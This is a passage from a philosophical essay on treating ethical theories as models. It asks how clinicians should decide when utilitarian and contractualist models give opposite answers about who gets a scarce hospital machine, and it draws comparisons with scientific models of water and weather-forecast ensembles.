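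However, people can recognise some outcomes as bad without a complete definition. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study had a shared understanding, so that alone is not enough. A group also needs at least a few fixed convictions, such as that nobody may deceive sick men in order to watch them die, and it can't have got them all from the model.

More modest purposes are easier to check. Bykvist and Roussos want models to make principles precise and locate disagreements, and we can tell whether the hospital's model did this without knowing who should get the machine. The case for modelling is strongest for these purposes and weaker for Wagner's clinicians, who have to treat somebody.

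Clinicians also have to act when the models disagree. The two models of water cause no trouble because scientists use them for different questions and know enough about molecules to explain why each works where it does. The utilitarian and contractualist models of the machine give opposite answers to the same question, and no deeper theory accepted by both sides explains when to trust each one.

Weather forecasters have a similar problem when their models disagree about the same day. They often combine the forecasts, giving more weight to models that have done better in the past. The hospital could try this, but it has no record of past successes that both sides would accept. The weights would have to reflect how well each model suits this kind of decision, rather than confidence that the model is true, since everyone agrees that the models are simplifications. The staff would also need to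 know how a loss of four years in total compares with ignoring the patient who has most to lose, so treating the theories as models has not removed the problem of scales. If the staff decline to put numbers on this comparison, they are left to judge which consideration matters more in this case, as Ross expected.
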